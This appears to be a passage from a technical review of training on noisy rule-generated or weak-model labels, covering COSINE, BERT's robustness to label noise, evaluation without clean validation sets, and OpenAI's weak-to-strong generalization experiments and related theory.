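The rule labels are not used directly after step 1. The targets come from a recent snapshot of the model, with no average over earlier ones, so any rule error that the model learned in step 1 can persist. On IMDb, the model began to overfit the rule labels in step 1 after 240 batches of 16 reviews, less than a quarter of one pass through the labelled reviews. It had hardly seen any review twice, so it must have been learning patterns in how the rules assign labels.

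Yu and colleagues also tested mixup on the same rule-generated labels. The table also includes SMART, which penalises changes in the prediction under small worst-case perturbations, much as virtual adversarial training does. MIT-R is a tagging task scored by F1, and in WiC, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Very early stopping | Mixup | SMART | COSINE | Clean labels |
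|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.25% | 84.63% | 85.40% | 86.12% | 87.52% | 91.41% |
| IMDb | 72.60% | 83.58% | 86.92% | 86.98% | 90.54% | 94.26% |
| Yelp | 74.89% | 81.76% | 92.05% | 88.58% | 95.97% | 97.27% |
| MIT-R | 70.95% | 72.97% | 73.68% | 73.66% | 76.61% | 88.51% |
| TREC | 62.25% | 65.67% | 66.83% | 68.17% | 82.59% | 96.68% |
| ChemProt | 44.80% | 51.34% | 51.59% | 48.26% | 54.36% | 79.65% |
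| WiC | 59.36% | 63.46% | 64.88% | 63.55% | 67.71% | 70.53% |

Mixup gained 7.8 points on average over ordinary training, but stopping training very early gained 5.2 on its own. Compared with early stopping, mixup added 10.3 points on Yelp and between 0.3 and 3.3 on the other datasets. Yu and colleagues do not report α, which controls how strongly mixup blends examples, so a different value might have done better.

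COSINE's gains depend on the feature term, weighting and confidence penalty that it adds to self-training on soft targets. Without them, self-training improved on early stopping by 8.5 points on TREC but by 2 points or less on the four other datasets tested.

In a further experiment on TREC, COSINE handled random label errors better than errors made by rules. When Yu and colleagues changed labels to a random wrong class, COSINE came close to the accuracy of fully supervised training as long as fewer than 40% of the labels were wrong. With labels from the TREC rules, which are wrong on 36% of the questions they label, its accuracy was 14 points below that of training on clean labels.

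The same paper tested mean teacher and virtual adversarial training only on WiC, where the training data combined clean labels with rule labels and unlabelled sentences. Test accuracy was 70.2% without either method, 70.9% with mean teacher, 71.2% with virtual adversarial training and 73.2% with COSINE. These small gains show little about resistance to wrong labels, because the clean labels could correct the rules' errors.

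### Random errors are a poor guide to rule errors

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared how the two kinds of label error affect BERT. They changed labels at random in AG News and IMDb, and used labels assigned by rules for news in two West African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to any text that named an African country or capital. The rule labels were wrong for 50% of the Hausa texts and 33% of the Yorùbá texts. In every case the researchers decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set with the same kind of errors.

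BERT lost only about 10 points of accuracy on AG News when 70% of the labels were randomly wrong. Pretraining gave it much of the robustness that Lee, Kim and Seo's small convolutional network reached only with virtual adversarial training. On Hausa, accuracy was up to 35 points lower with rule labels than with clean ones. The comparison is not quite even because Hausa had only 2,045 training texts and AG News had 108,000.

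Zhu and colleagues then tried four remedies: two that model the transition matrix, co-teaching, and label smoothing. They even gave one method the true transition matrix and gave co-teaching the true noise rate. The best remedy improved on early stopping by less than 4 points when label errors were random and by less than 1.5 when they came from labelling rules. They did not test temporal ensembling, mean teacher, virtual adversarial training or mixup.

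The losses may explain why the remedies failed. When training stopped on AG News with 70% random errors, a randomly chosen mislabelled text had a more than 90% chance of having a higher loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. With rule errors the chance was much lower, so BERT was fitting right and wrong labels at similar rates. DivideMix sorts labels by loss and ELR relies on early predictions, so both would have less information for telling wrong labels from right ones here.

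### Would the clean labels serve better as training data?

COSINE and similar methods need no clean labels for training, but their developers used clean validation sets to choose settings and decide when to stop. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu and colleagues examined how such methods perform without those sets, and whether training on the sets would work better. They tested RoBERTa on eight WRENCH datasets with ordinary training, COSINE, the self-training method BOND and two methods that learn to reweight or correct labels.

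Every method beat the rules when the validation labels were clean, but none clearly did when the rules made the validation labels. Networks chosen using the rule-made labels were no better than networks with randomly chosen settings. These labels share their errors with the training labels, unlike SELF's noisy validation labels, so a network that copies the rules scores well in validation.

The researchers then trained RoBERTa directly on small samples of the clean labels for a fixed 6,000 steps, without validation. COSINE used the same samples for validation.

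- With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE was more accurate.
- With ten per class, direct training overtook it on three of the four text classification datasets. AG News needed about 20.
- For finding names, direct training needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. The 400 amount to 0.3% of the sentences that the rules had labelled.

Yu and colleagues reported that supervised training needed about 750 clean labels to match COSINE on AG News. They did not count the clean labels used for validation.

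The simplest way to combine rule labels and clean labels is to train normally on the rule labels, then continue training on the clean ones. Even with five clean examples per class, this did about as well as COSINE followed by the same training on clean labels. With 50 per class, using the rule labels at all added less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

The second phase worked best when about half of the clean labels contradicted the rules. Accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% agreed with the rules, because agreement can reinforce what the network has wrongly learned. Early in training, a model pretrained on 100 billion words predicted the true labels better than the rule labels it was learning from. Models pretrained on one or ten million words fitted the rule labels sooner.

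Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the noise rate may be able to choose settings without clean labels. They also note that their labels came mostly from simple rules, not language models, and that all eight datasets are in English. A few examples per class may not be enough in a language without a strong pretrained model. Their case is strongest as an objection to how researchers evaluated these methods, since the methods did improve on the rules once someone had chosen good settings.

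### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

A small language model can supply the labels instead of rules. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

They trained a small model on the true labels of half a dataset and let it label the other half. A larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learned from the true labels and served as a ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

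(student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

In an experiment on ImageNet, accuracy was 56.6% for the weak model, 64.2% for the student and 74.9% for the ceiling. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the weak model and the ceiling, or 42%, whereas a student that only imitated the weak model would recover none.

On 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the weak model was very small, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest weak models, but more than 40% when the two models were similar in size. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

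### How the student comes to imitate errors

When the student was much larger than the weak model, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. As with COSINE on IMDb, the student could not have been memorising examples through repetition. It was learning how the weak model answers. On the language datasets, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have made the recovered share 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels.

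How often a student agrees with the weak model is another measure of how much it copies that model's errors. A perfect student would agree with the weak model as often as the weak model is right. Actual students often agreed with it noticeably more, so they were copying some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

Burns and colleagues used linear classifiers on a set of science questions to test how the kind of label error affects the student. The weak classifier used only some of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly, and the student was only slightly more accurate than the weak classifier. When they instead trained the student on correct labels with enough random flips to match the weak classifier's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then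 added random flips to the labels of one weak classifier. The student learned to ignore the flips but still reproduced the classifier's systematic errors, so its accuracy roughly matched the classifier's.

### The confidence loss and averaged targets

To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues mixed the student's own predictions into the target. Let y(k) be the weak model's probability for class k, and let h(k) be 1 for the class the student currently favours and 0 for the other. The student trains with cross-entropy against

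t(k) = (1 − w) · y(k) + w · h(k)

Over the first fifth of training, the weight w rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The method determines the student's predicted class using a threshold that splits each batch in half, which assumes that the two classes are equally common.

Suppose the weak model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.6. Without the extra term, the target is 0.2, so training pulls the student towards the wrong answer. With w = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8, so training makes the student more confident in the true answer.

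Averaged targets start from the same idea, that the model's own predictions can be better than the label, but they behave differently from there:

1. **Source.** Averaged targets draw on earlier predictions or weights. The confidence loss uses only the current prediction.
2. **Form.** An averaged target keeps its uncertainty. The confidence loss rounds the prediction to a definite answer.
3. **Under steady pressure from a wrong label.** An averaged target drifts towards the label. In the example above, the prediction settles at 0.8, the rounded answer does not change, and the target stays where it is.
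4. **After a lapse.** If other examples push the student's probability below the threshold, the rounded answer flips and the target drops at once from 0.8 to 0.05. An average would still contain the earlier predictions.

The confidence loss has no memory of past predictions, so it depends on the student being right when w becomes large. ELR did worse than ordinary training without its memory. The confidence loss probably avoids this problem because its student is pretrained. ELR's networks started from random weights, while a large language model may favour the right answer soon after training begins.

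With the smallest weak model and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer errors, and the gain from stopping training when true accuracy peaked fell from 15 percentage points to about 5. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Weight averaging and consistency in the same experiments

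Burns and colleagues also tried two methods similar to the image methods. One kept an exponential moving average of the student's weights. The other had the student rephrase each text and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. Neither improved on ordinary training, though the researchers tested the rephrasing method on only some of the language datasets.

Consistency training may have failed because a paraphrase often preserves whatever misled the weak model. A student that imitates the weak model can then give the same wrong answer to both versions, which the consistency loss doesn't penalise. The weak model's errors resemble the concentrated errors in the earlier cluster example, where consistency training spreads a mistake.

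Stronger weight decay, dropout and generalised cross-entropy brought no significant improvement either. Keeping only the labels the weak model was most confident in helped when about 60% of its labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. These were preliminary trials without careful tuning, and Burns and colleagues note that regularisation could matter more for students that fit weak labels easily. They report no tests of mixup, virtual adversarial training or temporal ensembling. The experiments on rule labels described above also left out temporal ensembling.

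### When a student corrects its teacher

Random-noise theory does not fit either setting, because a rule or a weak model always gives the same text the same label. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan therefore base their analysis on which texts the teacher mislabels. They also point out that an earlier bound could not explain how a student becomes more accurate than its labels. When 20% of the labels are wrong, that bound guarantees only that the student's error on the labelled texts is at most 64%.

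In one example, one rule labels texts containing "incredible" as positive and another labels texts containing "horrible" as negative. A student model that only counts words can put all its weight on these two words, fit every label and learn nothing about texts that contain neither. A linear classifier built on a pretrained model's sentence features did better than the rules and made reasonable predictions for those texts.

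The theory explains the difference through neighbours, such as paraphrases. For example, the rules label "an incredible waste of time" as positive and "a horrible waste of time" as negative, so a student that gives both the same answer must disagree with one of the labels.

The rest of the argument uses the expansion assumption, with two changes to suit language models. First, only sets of texts that the student could plausibly get wrong together need to expand, so the condition depends on the student as well as the data. The word-counting student can easily separate "incredible" from "horrible", so the theory gives no guarantee for it. The linear classifiers that could reproduce their teacher exactly failed in a similar way on science questions.

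Second, the student need only be consistent on average, whereas Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns worst-case changes. The guarantee therefore still holds if a few paraphrases change the student's prediction. For example, if a text and a random neighbour receive different predictions 2% of the time, then for at least 90% of texts no more than a fifth of the neighbours can differ. Lang and colleagues' result also covers texts without labels, however many there are. Adapting the older theorem to cover them would require rules that match at least two thirds of the texts, and the rules in Yu and colleagues' version of AG News match only 56%.

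Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked from a finite sample, and their limited experiments suggest that it holds on real data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes the student's improvement over the weak model to texts that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and one that only the strong model can. The student learns the second pattern from the weak model's labels on these texts, then applies it where the weak model fails.

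The theory of Lang and colleagues describes a student that has minimised its error on the weak labels, so it does not cover when to stop training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that make the stopping point a central concern, because too much training on the weak labels makes the student overfit them. In its analysis, the student also does well only if the weak model is accurate and its stated probabilities match how often it is right.
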